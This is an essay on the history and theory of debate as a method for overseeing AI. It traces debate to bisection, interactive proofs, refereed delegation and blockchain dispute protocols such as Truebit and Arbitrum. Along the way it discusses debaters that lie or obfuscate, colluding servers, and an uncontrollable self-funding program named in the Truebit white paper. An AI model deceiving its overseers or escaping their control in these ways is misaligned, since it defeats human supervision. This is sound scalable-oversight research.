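This way of settling a dispute about a long computation is called bisection, and it was already old by 2018. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that many classical results about PSPACE rely on it. Students also meet the theorem as a game. Goldberg (2022) uses the Formula Game to teach it in the Oxford lecture slides *Computational Complexity*. Two players take turns setting the variables of a logical formula to true or false. One wants the formula to be true, and the other wants it to be false.

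The theorem supports debate less strongly than it may seem to. It assumes perfect players and a judge who never makes a mistake, and nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P, although nearly everyone in the field believes it. Irving and colleagues themselves describe these arguments as "analogies only".

### Counting primes by argument

The 2018 paper's example of bisection is a dispute about prime numbers, and the method works the same way with small numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong.

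| Halving | Alice's claim | Truth | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 primes in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 3 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 4 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | Neither is prime | 15 |

The judge checks whether 15 is prime, finds that it is 3 × 5, and gives Bob the win. This took four additions and one test, whereas counting the primes directly would have taken 16 tests. Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but she couldn't leave it out, because the judge would have noticed if her two numbers didn't add up to the total. If she had given the correct count, six, and split every range correctly, Bob could have kept objecting until only one number was left and still lost.

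For the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰, the judge needs 100 halvings and still only one test. The best counting method that *AI safety via debate* cites takes slightly more than 2^(n/2) steps for primes up to 2ⁿ, or around 10¹⁵ steps when n is 100. The debaters have to do that work or something like it. Bob must know which half contains the error, and if he knows only that the total is wrong, he could be stuck. Researchers later named this the obfuscated arguments problem.

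Bisection also fails when chance is involved. Suppose Alice claims to have simulated 100 tosses of a fair coin and got 100 heads. No matter how Bob narrows the dispute, he ends at a single toss that came up heads, which is not suspicious on its own. *AI safety via debate* describes this problem for random simulations in general and leaves it open.

Debating even a simple average takes many rounds. In *Safety at OpenAI*, a talk from April 2019, Irving (2019) used the example of average human height. Halving a population of seven billion until one person is left takes 33 rounds. He suggested a shortcut in which Alice states a number, one person is picked at random, and Alice loses points equal to the square of the difference between her number and that person's height. Her best strategy is then to state the true average, and the judge has to measure only one person. Irving was still working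 out the rules of debate a year after proposing it, which suggests that he had not simply taken it from existing theory.

### Older results about weak judges

The earliest relevant work was on alternation and had nothing to do with trust. *Alternation* (Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, 1981) describes an imaginary machine that can choose between several next steps. At some points it accepts if any of the choices leads to acceptance, and at others only if all of them do. The choices can be seen as moves by two players, one who wants the machine to accept and one who doesn't. In polynomial time, such a machine can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary machine can solve with polynomial memory. This is essentially the theorem behind debate. The US standards agency NIST traces alternation to two conference papers from 1976 and notes that it began as a model of parallel computation.

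Interactive proofs introduced a powerful prover who may be lying. The prover tries to convince a weak verifier of some claim, and the verifier asks questions. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) credit interactive proofs to two 1985 papers, one by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff and the other by Babai.

In a common illustration, a colour-blind verifier holds a red ball and a green ball, and the prover says they are different colours. The verifier puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and then asks the prover whether she swapped them. A prover who sees two different colours always knows. If the balls were the same colour, the prover would have to guess, and would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million tries. The verifier relies on questions the prover can't predict, rather than on an opponent to challenge the prover.

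In 1992 Adi Shamir published the proof that interactive proofs can decide every problem in PSPACE, a result usually written IP = PSPACE. The verifier and prover first turn the question into a statement about polynomials over a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a false claim will almost certainly fail a check at a random point. In principle, a weak judge therefore needs only one powerful agent, not two, to decide any problem in PSPACE.

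A second prover does add power in MIP = NEXP, which Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved around 1990. NEXP is a larger class, in which even checking a solution may take exponential time. These two provers are partners, though. The verifier questions them separately and looks for contradictions.

The work most like debate began a few years later. *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Approximation Algorithms for PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1993) describes two powerful players who take turns writing on a "debate tape". Player 1 tries to convince a polynomial-time verifier that the answer is yes, and player 0 tries to convince it that the answer is no. The journal version, *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (1995), proves that the verifier can handle exactly the problems in PSPACE while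 reading only a constant number of bits of the debate, chosen with a few random coin tosses.

Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian studied similar refereed games in 1997. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Feige and Kilian had two provers compete before a polynomial-time verifier and used algebra to finish the game in fewer rounds than standard interactive proofs need. In 2011, Drucker improved the 1990s construction in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* so that the debates could be much shorter.

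Condon and her co-authors came closest to the 2018 proposal, and they also used the word "debate". Their debate systems have opposed players, a much weaker judge, and a proof that the player with the true answer can win. They lack the remaining part of the four-part test because the players are mathematical abstractions that nobody trains or supervises. Condon and her co-authors wanted to show that, for certain problems, finding even an approximate answer is as hard as finding an exact one. Alternation is closer to the proof that Irving and colleagues used, but further from their purpose, because it has no judge to convince.

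### How loose the connection was

Later papers often place debate in the tradition of interactive proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues present the 2018 proposal as an example of a natural correspondence between interactive proofs and the training of AI systems. Chen and colleagues count it among the work that uses tools from theoretical cryptography. These classifications are reasonable, but they are poor evidence of where the idea came from.

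*AI safety via debate* cites only one work on complexity theory, the third edition of Michael Sipser's *Introduction to the Theory of Computation*. It doesn't cite the papers on interactive proofs, the 1993 debate systems, or Feige and Kilian. The authors could have known this literature without citing it, and Christiano, who has a doctorate in learning theory, probably knew some of it. But anyone consciously adapting a paper about two players debating before a weak verifier would surely have mentioned it. More likely, they recognised a textbook theorem in a game they had already derived from amplification and AlphaGo.

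In his 2019 slides, Irving explained why he did not want the stronger results. Debate reaches PSPACE directly, because the agents "just play the game". He noted that if directness didn't matter, one agent could reach PSPACE through IP = PSPACE and two could reach NEXP through MIP = NEXP, but those proofs rely on what he called "nasty finite field constructions". A system that plays well on ordinary Go boards would probably play badly if someone first scrambled the boards with algebra, and he expected a system that had learned to argue in ordinary language to have the same problem with scrambled arguments.

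His rule of thumb was that such analogies should "relativize". A result relativizes if it still holds when the computation can consult a black box, which gives answers but can't be inspected. Human judgement is a black box because there is no code to turn into polynomials. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that IP = PSPACE is false once computations can consult a black box, but the direct argument for debate still works because consulting the box is just one more step the debaters can dispute.

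An opponent can greatly reduce how much the judge has to check. Suppose an answer depends on a million yes-or-no human judgements, and is "yes" if an odd number of them are yes. One false judgement reverses the answer. If a single prover reported all million and lied about one, a judge who rechecked 1,000 at random would have only a one in 1,000 chance of catching the lie. An opponent who knows where the lie is can point to it, so the judge has to recheck only that judgement. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that single-prover methods can't work for all computations of this sort, for essentially the same reason.

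There is a good mathematical argument, then, for having two agents. Chen and colleagues go further and write that the aim of relativization drove researchers to study debate. That may be true of the later theory, but the 2018 paper gives different reasons for the second agent, chiefly that it can point out flaws the judge would miss. Irving may already have had black boxes in mind in 2018, but the slides show only that he did by April 2019.

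*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) criticizes the original paper more bluntly, for mentioning the zero-sum game without formalizing or analyzing it. This is somewhat unfair, because the original paper sets out the rules in notation and proves a theorem about perfect play. The criticism holds for everything else, such as how agents with limited computing power would behave.

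The mathematics probably mattered most because it reassured the authors, since the theorem gave them a clean case in which the honest player wins and a short debate is enough. They needed very little theory for that reassurance. Christiano's argument about counting trees uses bisection without naming any complexity class, and someone else could have defended a version of debate in the same informal way.

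### Proof-system methods enter in 2023

The 2018 theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, which no AI system has. An honest debater might need an exponential number of steps to defend a true answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues addressed this in November 2023 with doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps and the judge needs far fewer. They took the name and inspiration from interactive proofs that let a client have an untrusted server run a computation and then check the result with little computation.

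In their simplest protocol, Alice writes down all T steps of a calculation, Bob points to one he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The judge may also question separate copies of each debater that can't see what the others have said, a technique Beth Barnes and Christiano had introduced to debate in 2020 as cross-examination. The honest debater needs only about T log T steps, and it wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge consults human judgement a fixed number of times, however long the calculation is.

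People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the protocol also needed a version that allows for chance. Alice states the probability that a person would say yes at each point. She and Bob then each choose a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, add the two, and keep only the fractional part. The result is random as long as either of them chose randomly, and it determines which answer the calculation uses. Alice therefore can't cheat as she did in the coin-toss example, by picking the chance outcomes that suit her. If Bob thinks one of her probabilities is wrong, he stops the debate and the judge puts the question to real people.

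The paper illustrates this with a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and says there is a three-quarters chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. Bob objects. Alice wins if about three quarters of the human raters see the flaw, and Bob wins if the share is far from that.

This version's guarantee requires that when every human probability shifts by some small amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K times that amount. Under this condition, the honest side wins at least three times in five, and repeating the debate makes the result more reliable. The number of human judgements grows with K² but not with the length of the calculation.

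The number of human answers the judge needs is fixed, but it can still be very large. With the constants in the published protocol and K equal to 1, the judge needs about 20 million to settle one objection. The proof establishes how the workload grows, with no attempt to keep the constants small, so it would be a mistake to read the theorem as an estimate of labour costs.

People must also be able to check the complete argument given enough time, which rules out the exponentially long computations that PSPACE includes. The debaters must be able to predict human judgement very accurately. The judge's answers can be noisy, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people are simply wrong about some questions.

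A complete argument can also be very long. Alice could shorten it by breaking her claim into parts and arguing about only one of them, but a dishonest Alice can choose parts so difficult that Bob can't tell which is false. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) dealt with this problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Alice, the prover, still breaks up the claim, but Bob, the estimator, only has to state how likely each part is to be true. Alice then chooses a part where she thinks his probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues there.

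Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, and one of them is false but nobody can tell which. Bob gives each part a 10% chance of being false. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she splits that part in the same way, the error shrinks to about one point. The protocol rewards her in proportion to the error she exposes, so she gains very little from making the false part impossible to find.

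An honest Alice has a harder time, because Bob can cast doubt on many parts of a good argument at once. Her guarantee therefore assumes that she can answer every subquestion she raises and that the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts cause only limited changes in the probability of the whole. For example, a claim about what most studies of a drug found is fairly stable if two thirds of them agree. The protocol tends to reject an unstable argument even when it is correct, which the authors consider the safe way to fail.

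Under these assumptions, training that reaches the right kind of equilibrium makes Alice answer correctly on all but a small share of questions, 5ε in the paper's notation. If ε is 1%, the argument has ten levels, and errors can at most double at each level, each assumption may fail on only about one question in 200,000. The computation Bob needs also grows by a factor of eight with each extra part, so Alice can use only a few parts at a time. The mathematics is also delicate. According to the July 2026 revision, an earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem, which three researchers, now co-authors, found and corrected.

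Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. For a calculation that a circuit of a million logic gates can perform, the judge has to read at most about 23. Alice writes down the output of every gate, Bob uses 20 bits to say which one is wrong, and the judge reads those 20 bits and three values at that gate. For any problem that debate can solve efficiently, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the question's length. This result returns to the assumption of all-powerful debaters and an error-free judge, so it is weak evidence about how much human attention a real debate would take.

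Chen and colleagues removed the second agent. They objected that debate needs two equally able models and an incentive for one of them to be truthful, which may be unrealistic. Their single prover can convince the judge if the computation is robust, meaning that its result doesn't change when a small share of the human answers are wrong. The odd-or-even example above is about as far from robust as possible. If the result stays the same when 1% of the answers are wrong, the judge can spot-check the answers, and the number of checks needed is roughly proportional to 100 (one divided by 1%) rather than to the length of the computation. They also have a method for black boxes with a simple algebraic structure, though human judgement is unlikely to have such a structure.

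Yael Kalai, one of the three authors, is a leading researcher on interactive proofs and delegated computation. When researchers from that field turned to supervising AI, they tried to do it with one prover. They wrote their paper in response to debate, so it can't show for certain what they would have proposed without it. Still, it suggests that researchers who came to AI safety from interactive proofs could easily have proposed something other than debate.

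### Four decades without an AI proposal

The long gap before 2018 may be a sign that debate required a rare combination of interests. Complexity theorists studied the games, AI researchers used self-play, and a small group worried about supervising systems stronger than themselves, but hardly anyone belonged to all three groups.

It is at least as plausible that nobody needed the idea. In the 1990s, AI systems could not argue about anything, and supervising superhuman ones was not a practical problem. Theorists used competing players when they had a reason to, such as to model parallel computation in 1976 and to study approximation in 1993. By 2013, Ran Canetti and colleagues had used competing provers to check the work of untrusted servers, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues note in their 2025 paper.

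How hard the idea seems to have been to find depends on when we start counting. Suppose, for illustration, that in any year when people want such a scheme, there is a 25% chance that someone proposes one. If we start in 1981, when *Alternation* was published, the chance of 37 years without a proposal is about one in 40,000, and we would have to conclude that the idea was very hard to find. If we start in 2014, when Christiano wrote about experts arguing before Judy, the chance of four years without one is 32%, which would not be surprising. The later date is much more reasonable, so the first three decades have almost no bearing on the delay.

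Events after 2018 fit the first explanation better. The original paper included a request for richer theoretical models. Yet when Brown-Cohen and colleagues surveyed the complexity theory of debate in 2023, the only earlier work on AI debate they listed was the 2018 paper and the 2020 write-up by Barnes and Christiano, which extended debate to NEXP. Both follow-ups shared an author with the 2018 paper, Christiano in 2020 and Irving in 2023. A group of interactive-proof specialists took eight years to offer an alternative, even though the 2018 paper had already stated the problem in their language. Without that paper, they would presumably have been slower.

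That evidence makes it unlikely that complexity theorists were about to propose debate on their own, though it is not decisive either, since language models were too weak for serious debates in 2018 and demand for the theory grew as the models improved. The inventor would more probably have been someone already working on oversight who remembered a standard theorem from a textbook. The mathematics would not have been an obstacle for that person in any year after 2014, and the delay would have depended on how many such people there were and what else they were trying.

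## Dispute protocols for outsourced computation

Before 2018, two groups outside AI needed a way for a weak judge to check computations. People who rented cloud computers wanted to know that the results were right without redoing the work. Blockchain developers, who build shared records kept by many computers at once, needed answers from outside machines that nobody had reason to trust. Engineers in both fields settled on the same design, in which rival parties dispute a computation and the judge checks one step of it.

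### Asking several servers

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) say in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* that none of the existing methods for checking outsourced computation was both general and practical. In their protocol, a weak client gives the same task to several powerful servers and is sure to find the right answer if at least one is honest, even without knowing which.

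This is refereed delegation of computation. *Specular* (2022), a paper on blockchains, describes a version with two servers:

1. Both servers run the program and report a result. If the results match, the client accepts them, because one server is honest.
2. If they differ, the client asks each server for the state of its computation partway through. The server sends only a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the state changes.
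3. The client narrows the dispute by bisection until the servers agree on the state before a single step and disagree on the state after it.
4. The client obtains the agreed state and runs that step itself.

Suppose the program takes 2²⁰ steps, or 1,048,576, and the dishonest server's run goes wrong at step 700,000.

| Halving | Step compared | Do the hashes match? | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
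| 1 | 524,288 | Yes | 524,288 |
| 2 | 786,432 | No | 262,144 |
| 3 | 655,360 | Yes | 131,072 |
| 4 | 720,896 | No | 65,536 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 699,999 | Yes | 1 |

The client now runs step 700,000, which might just add two numbers, and finds out which server gave the wrong result. The servers have sent it 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes, plus the data for that step.

The honest server has run the whole program, so it can always find the error by comparing every state. This avoids the obfuscated arguments problem. The servers must not collude, though. If both report the same false result, the client accepts it in the first step.

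### A judge weaker than a laptop

Ethereum is a blockchain that runs programs, known as smart contracts, as well as recording payments. At the time of these papers, every miner (a computer that helped maintain the record) had to repeat every computation, which made the network very slow. *Arbitrum* (Kalodner, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2018) estimated that Ethereum could compute about 1,600 hashes per second, while a laptop from 2013 managed 1.7 million, so Ethereum, as the judge, was about a thousand times slower than one ordinary computer.

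Reitwiessner (2016), in *From Smart Contracts to Courts with not so Smart Judges*, compared a smart contract to a judge with little computing power who can still decide hard cases by setting the defender against the prosecutor. In his first example, two outsiders disagree about whether White can force a win from a chess position, so the contract has them play it out, one as White and the other as Black. The contract has to check that each move is legal, but it needs no understanding of strategy. Two years later, Irving and colleagues used Go to explain debate in almost the same way.

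Reitwiessner also added deposits. Anyone may submit the result of a computation with a deposit, and anyone may challenge it by putting down their own. The loser's deposit goes to the winner, minus a percentage so that a cheat gains nothing by challenging himself. If everyone expects the truth to win, disputes should be rare. Christiano's 2014 scheme, in which people bet before a judge called Judy, has much the same structure, including a payment to the judge when the parties fail to settle.

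In Reitwiessner's larger example, a 4 GHz computer runs for five seconds, which he treats as 20 billion steps. That takes 35 halvings (he writes 43, apparently by mistake). He estimates that such a dispute would last about half an hour on Ethereum.

### Truebit and the missing challenger

*A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) turned this into a full design called Truebit. Someone with a task offers a fee, and a lottery picks a Solver to do the work. Anyone who has put down a deposit can check the answer and become a Challenger. Ethereum's miners act as judges. They enforce the rules and time limits, and at the end they check a single step.

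The Solver can post more than one hash at a time. If it posts 32 evenly spaced hashes per round and the Challenger names the first one that looks wrong, a dispute over 2²⁰ steps takes four rounds. Each hash is the root of a Merkle tree, a structure that lets the Solver later prove to the judges what was in one small part of memory without showing them the full state of the program.

Finding someone willing to check was harder. If Solvers expect to be caught, they won't cheat, so checkers find no errors and earn nothing. Once the checkers leave, cheating becomes profitable again. Truebit therefore makes Solvers submit a wrong answer on purpose about once in every thousand tasks and pays a jackpot to whoever finds it. If checking a task costs $1, the jackpot has to be at least about $1,000. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimated that the tax to fund this would be 5 to 50 times the cost of the task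 itself.

Kalodner and colleagues objected that even this might fail, because one checker can pose as several and make the shared reward too small for anyone else to bother. They proved that every reward scheme of the type Truebit uses has an equilibrium with only one real checker, who could then cheat at will. Debate doesn't need to recruit checkers, because the developer supplies the opponent and trains it to dispute the other side's claims.

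### Arbitrum

In Arbitrum, the person who creates a program also names its managers, who will often be the people with an interest in the result. A manager reports what the program did by posting a claim and a deposit. The claim stands unless another manager challenges it within a set time, which also requires a deposit. The two then settle the dispute by bisection. The first manager splits the claim in half and the challenger chooses which half to contest, and they repeat this until only one instruction is left. The first manager then supplies a short proof that the instruction gives the claimed result, and the blockchain checks the proof.

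The loser forfeits the deposit. Half goes to the winner and half to the Verifier, Arbitrum's name for whatever system does the checking. One honest manager is enough to stop a false claim. Truebit offers a similar guarantee. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (Koch and Reitwießner, 2018) states that it needs a single honest participant who checks the computation.

Arbitrum discards a challenged claim even if its author wins the dispute, and the author then has to submit it again. Without this rule, a liar could get a false claim accepted as proven by having an accomplice challenge it and lose on purpose. As in debate, surviving a challenge is good evidence for a claim only if the challenger was trying to win.

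The rules also allow a malicious manager to cause delays by challenging everything, losing half a deposit each time. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) handles many such opponents by grouping parties that make the same claim and running a knockout tournament. An honest party facing about a thousand rival claims would have to win around ten matches.

### Who borrowed from whom

| Date | Step | Relation to earlier work |
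|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz show how a weak judge can use rival helpers | Pure theory |
| October 2011 | Refereed delegation for cloud computing | Continues the theory of refereed games |
| February 2016 | Reitwiessner's post on Ethereum | Credits the 1988 paper |
| March 2017 | First Truebit white paper | Builds on its authors' work from 2016 |
| August 2018 | Arbitrum paper, with a prototype | Cites refereed delegation and Truebit |
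| 2020 | Arbitrum's developers report a running system | Develops the 2018 design |

*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* came 23 years after the theory, and Riva links to code for it on his research page, *Ben Riva*. Canetti himself later placed that work in a line of research that starts with the 1988 paper, so it was not an independent discovery.

The blockchain work was partly an independent rediscovery. The Truebit white paper first came out in March 2017, according to EtherWorld's *TrueBit*. In the November 2017 version, Teutsch and Reitwießner write that the idea for their game is essentially due to Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, and that they later discovered it independently. As evidence, they cite Reitwießner's post from February 2016 and a paper that Teutsch wrote with three others that June. Reitwießner did know the theory, and he guessed that his result for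 general computations was "most likely not a new result". He reinvented the step from the theory to a practical protocol.

This happened more than four years after refereed delegation was published, so publication doesn't always prevent a second discovery. It would probably have been more effective at preventing one for debate, because the few people working on AI oversight were a smaller and more connected group than cryptographers and blockchain developers.

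Arbitrum's independence is harder to judge. Kalodner and colleagues call parts of their protocol "very similar" to refereed delegation and say Truebit's disputes work in a similar way, but they don't say where they got the idea. USENIX, the conference organiser, listed their paper on 9 May 2018, six days after OpenAI announced debate. The two groups had evidently been working at the same time on schemes with the same mathematical core.

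They were also quick to build it. The prototype computed 970,000 hashes per second on the same laptop, more than half the laptop's normal speed. Later in 2018, Kalodner wrote in *Introducing Arbitrum, a new layer 2 solution* that he had co-founded a company, Offchain Labs, and was building a version for Ethereum. By 2020, Felten was describing a running system in *Arbitrum 2.0*.

### How close this came to debate

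Truebit and Arbitrum clearly meet two parts of the four-part test, since they have opposing parties and a judge much weaker than those parties. They also have a stronger argument for honesty than debate does, because a false claim about a computation must contain a false step, and the judge can check that step perfectly. But the parties are people or companies running ordinary software. The verdict redistributes their deposits, which may keep them honest, but it isn't used to train anything.

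Replacing the parties with AI agents would not be enough. Truebit could settle whether someone ran a program correctly, for example whether a particular neural network really gives the answer "Bali" when asked about a traveller's vacation. It couldn't settle whether Bali is a good choice, and oversight is mostly about questions of that kind, for which nobody has a program that is known to give the right answer.

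The Truebit white paper lists uses in machine learning. One is a program that makes and sells art and uses the income to improve its own code, with access to computing power that nobody can cut off. Another is a market in which data scientists get paid for their models without having to trust the buyer's tests. Neither is a way for people to supervise an AI system, and the first would make supervision harder.

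An essay by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin seems to be the closest anyone in this field came to proposing debate before May 2018. In *Why Cryptoeconomics and X-Risk Researchers Should Listen to Each Other More*, published in July 2016, Buterin (2016) argued that the two fields share the basic problem of how to control a complex and clever system with a simple and stupid one. He wrote that in AI safety, agents with an IQ of 150 try to control agents with an IQ of 6,000, while in cryptoeconomics, agents with an IQ of 5 try to control agents with an IQ of 150.

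Buterin knew about dispute protocols. Five months earlier, Reitwiessner had thanked him for suggesting how to hash the computer's memory. Yet Buterin's essay recommends formal proofs about software, rules that force delays, and having separate teams build the same component, and it doesn't mention setting two AI systems against each other. This single case is telling because he didn't apply the protocol to AI safety, even though he was thinking about AI safety at the time and had described the problem as one of a weak overseer. The essay is short and covers a lot of ground, so he may have left the idea out, but there is no sign that he had it.

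Canetti came to machine learning much later, with *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025), in which two competing provers help a weak learner choose the more accurate of two models. Their example is predicting how proteins interact, where checking a prediction may take an expensive laboratory experiment. The learner would normally need something like 10,000 tests to measure each model's error to within one percentage point. In this scheme, the provers run the tests and report the results. If they disagree about one, the learner repeats only that test and trusts whichever prover was right. The scheme evaluates finished models and doesn't train the provers. The paper appeared 14 years after refereed delegation and seven years after debate, so the people who knew these protocols best were apparently not close to turning them into a method of AI oversight in 2018.

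### Need, speed and exact steps

The theory went unused for decades, but the protocols appeared quickly once engineers needed them. Ethereum went live in July 2015, and Reitwiessner published his scheme about seven months later. Teutsch and his colleagues followed within another four months. The lag was longer for cloud computing, about five years counting from 2006, when Amazon began renting out computing power by the hour.

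These delays are short, but the case was chosen because somebody did find the design. The need was also unusually clear. Ethereum was already a weak judge surrounded by strong parties with a motive to cheat, and people could make money by fixing this. In November 2016, one project that planned to use Truebit for checking raised about $8.6 million in a morning. Hardly anyone in AI had a comparable need in 2018, because people could still check most of what AI systems produced.

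Engineers also had an easier design problem than debate poses. A program has exactly one correct state after each step, so two honest parties will always produce the same hash, and a single wrong bit will change it. Two honest experts on the minimum wage would write different arguments, with no agreed halfway point at which to compare them. A hash also fixes what a party has claimed, whereas a debater can say that a word like "efficient" meant something else. Finally, a computer can run the last disputed step of a program, but a person judging a debate has to interpret a sentence and may get it wrong.

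Even though the steps of a computation are exact, making them easy to check took some work. Truebit's developers planned to use a processor design from Google but dropped it, partly because it was too complex. They replaced it with WebAssembly, whose instructions they then had to divide into smaller ones. Arbitrum's developers designed their own virtual machine so that the proof for any single instruction would stay small. Truebit also requires a program to take the same steps every time, because otherwise the judges could not tell who was right.

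Someone turning Truebit into debate would have had to give up most of these advantages, accepting a judge who makes mistakes and arguments that have no single correct form, and still believe that honesty would tend to win. Irving and colleagues supported that belief with an analogy and a call for experiments. A blockchain engineer, used to guarantees that hold even when real money is at stake, might well have found this unconvincing.

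## Earlier ideas for setting experts or AI systems against each other

Economists had long studied judges who can't rerun a program and have to rely on evidence from people who care about the outcome. This is harder than checking a server's arithmetic and closer to overseeing an AI system. Several of the economic models include a proof that the judge learns the truth. People who wrote about advanced AI before 2018 also considered having untrusted systems check one another, but they mostly didn't explain why an honest system would win.

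### When opponents reveal everything

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In their model, the parties can stay silent but can't lie, and they can prove the facts they reveal. A decision maker then acts on what they have shown.

A sophisticated decision maker may not need competition. Suppose the seller of a used car can prove its quality on a scale from 1 to 10. A seller whose car is a 10 will prove it. A buyer who realises this knows that a silent seller's car is a 9 at best. A seller whose car is a 9 therefore also gains by proving it, and the same reasoning continues down the scale. The buyer can learn the truth from one self-interested seller, but only if the buyer knows what the seller could have proved and what the seller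 wants.

A naive buyer doesn't draw these conclusions, and Milgrom and Roberts found that adding competitors doesn't generally solve the problem. Two dealers selling the same model may both want to hide the same fault. Competition helps much more when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. If one side in a lawsuit wants higher damages and the other wants lower damages, every relevant fact helps one of them, and that side will reveal it. Even a judge who takes all the evidence at face value can then reach the right decision. Debate's zero-sum rule creates this kind of opposition, so there is nothing that both agents would want to hide.

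In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin (1998) compared an arbitrator who hears two opposing parties with one who relies on his own investigation. Shin found the adversarial procedure strictly better, even if the investigating arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. The advantage comes from putting the burden of proof on the right party.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a builder claims that a client owes him money, and the claim has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, the builder can prove it 80% of the time. If it is false, the client can disprove it 20% of the time. When neither proves anything, the arbitrator should side with the client, because a builder with a true claim would usually have proof. This rule fails only when the claim is true and the builder has no proof, which happens in 10% of cases. Suppose instead that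 the arbitrator investigates alone and finds the answer half the time, the average of 80% and 20%. The arbitrator then has to guess in the other half and gets 25% of all cases wrong.

Debate relies on a similar inference, that the objections an agent didn't make would have failed. In an earlier version, *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1997), Shin also found increasing returns to improving an interested party's information, but found no such effect for the arbitrator's information. This is encouraging for debate, where the debaters keep improving while the judge stays the same.

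Other economists were less sure about the adversarial procedure. In *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) had each party show only its most favourable piece of evidence, while a neutral investigator averaged a sample. If five measurements were −2, −1, 0, 1 and 8, the parties would show −2 and 8, and a judge who split the difference would say 3, although the average is 1.2. Kobayashi and Froeb concluded that neither system dominates the other, because interested parties have better information but the investigator is neutral.

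### Paying advocates by the verdict

The parties in these models already have their evidence. In *Advocates* (1999), Dewatripont and Tirole considered how to get people to look for evidence when the decision maker can't observe their effort and can only reward them based on the final decision.

Suppose a town can build a road, build a railway or do nothing. A search for good evidence in favour of either project succeeds half the time. If there is good evidence for both, it cancels out and the town does nothing. The town hires one investigator and pays her only if it builds something. If she looks into only the road, she has a 50% chance of being paid. If she looks into both projects, her chance is still 50%, because exactly one of the two searches succeeds half the time. The second search would take effort without improving her chance of being paid, so she skips it.

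With two advocates, the town pays one if it chooses the road and the other if it chooses the railway. An advocate wins only if his search succeeds and his opponent's fails, so he has a 25% chance if he searches and none if he doesn't. If the reward is more than four times the cost of searching, both will search, and the town learns about both projects.

This is close to debate's training signal, since the agents in debate are also rewarded only according to the verdict. Dewatripont and Tirole explain why such a crude reward can still make two opponents do useful work. But their advocates already know how to search for information and only need an incentive to do it, whereas training also has to produce the skill.

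### Two reports out of five

*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) studies a listener who doesn't have time to hear everything. The model fits one of the paper's examples, an argument over which of two television channels is better. An expert has written a report for each weekday on which channel is better that day. The right answer is the channel that wins on at least three of the five days. Both debaters know the findings of all five reports, and the listener knows none of them. Debaters can show only reports that favour their own channel, and they can't forge any.

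Glazer and Rubinstein allowed the debaters to show only two reports in total. If there were time for three, the listener could ask one debater to show three in his favor and rule against him if he couldn't. The five reports can come out in 2⁵ = 32 ways, and Glazer and Rubinstein looked for the rules that lead to a wrong verdict in the fewest of them.

| Rule | Wrong verdicts out of 32 |
|---|---|
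| One debater wins by showing any two reports | 10 |
| One debater wins by showing two reports from Monday to Wednesday, or both Thursday's and Friday's | 4 |
| Both debaters show one report at the same time, under the best rule | 5 |
| One debater shows a report and the other answers with one, under the best rule | 3 |

Taking turns works best, but the rule that achieves this is strange:

| First debater shows | Second debater wins only by answering with |
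|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

Suppose the first debater's channel is better only on Monday and Wednesday. If he shows Monday's report, his opponent answers with Tuesday's, and if he shows Wednesday's, with Thursday's. He rightly loses either way. He wrongly wins if his channel is better only on Monday and Tuesday, because his opponent can't answer Monday's report with Tuesday's. The same happens if it is better only on Wednesday and Thursday. He wrongly loses if his channel is better on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, because Tuesday's and Thursday's reports are enough to answer all three.

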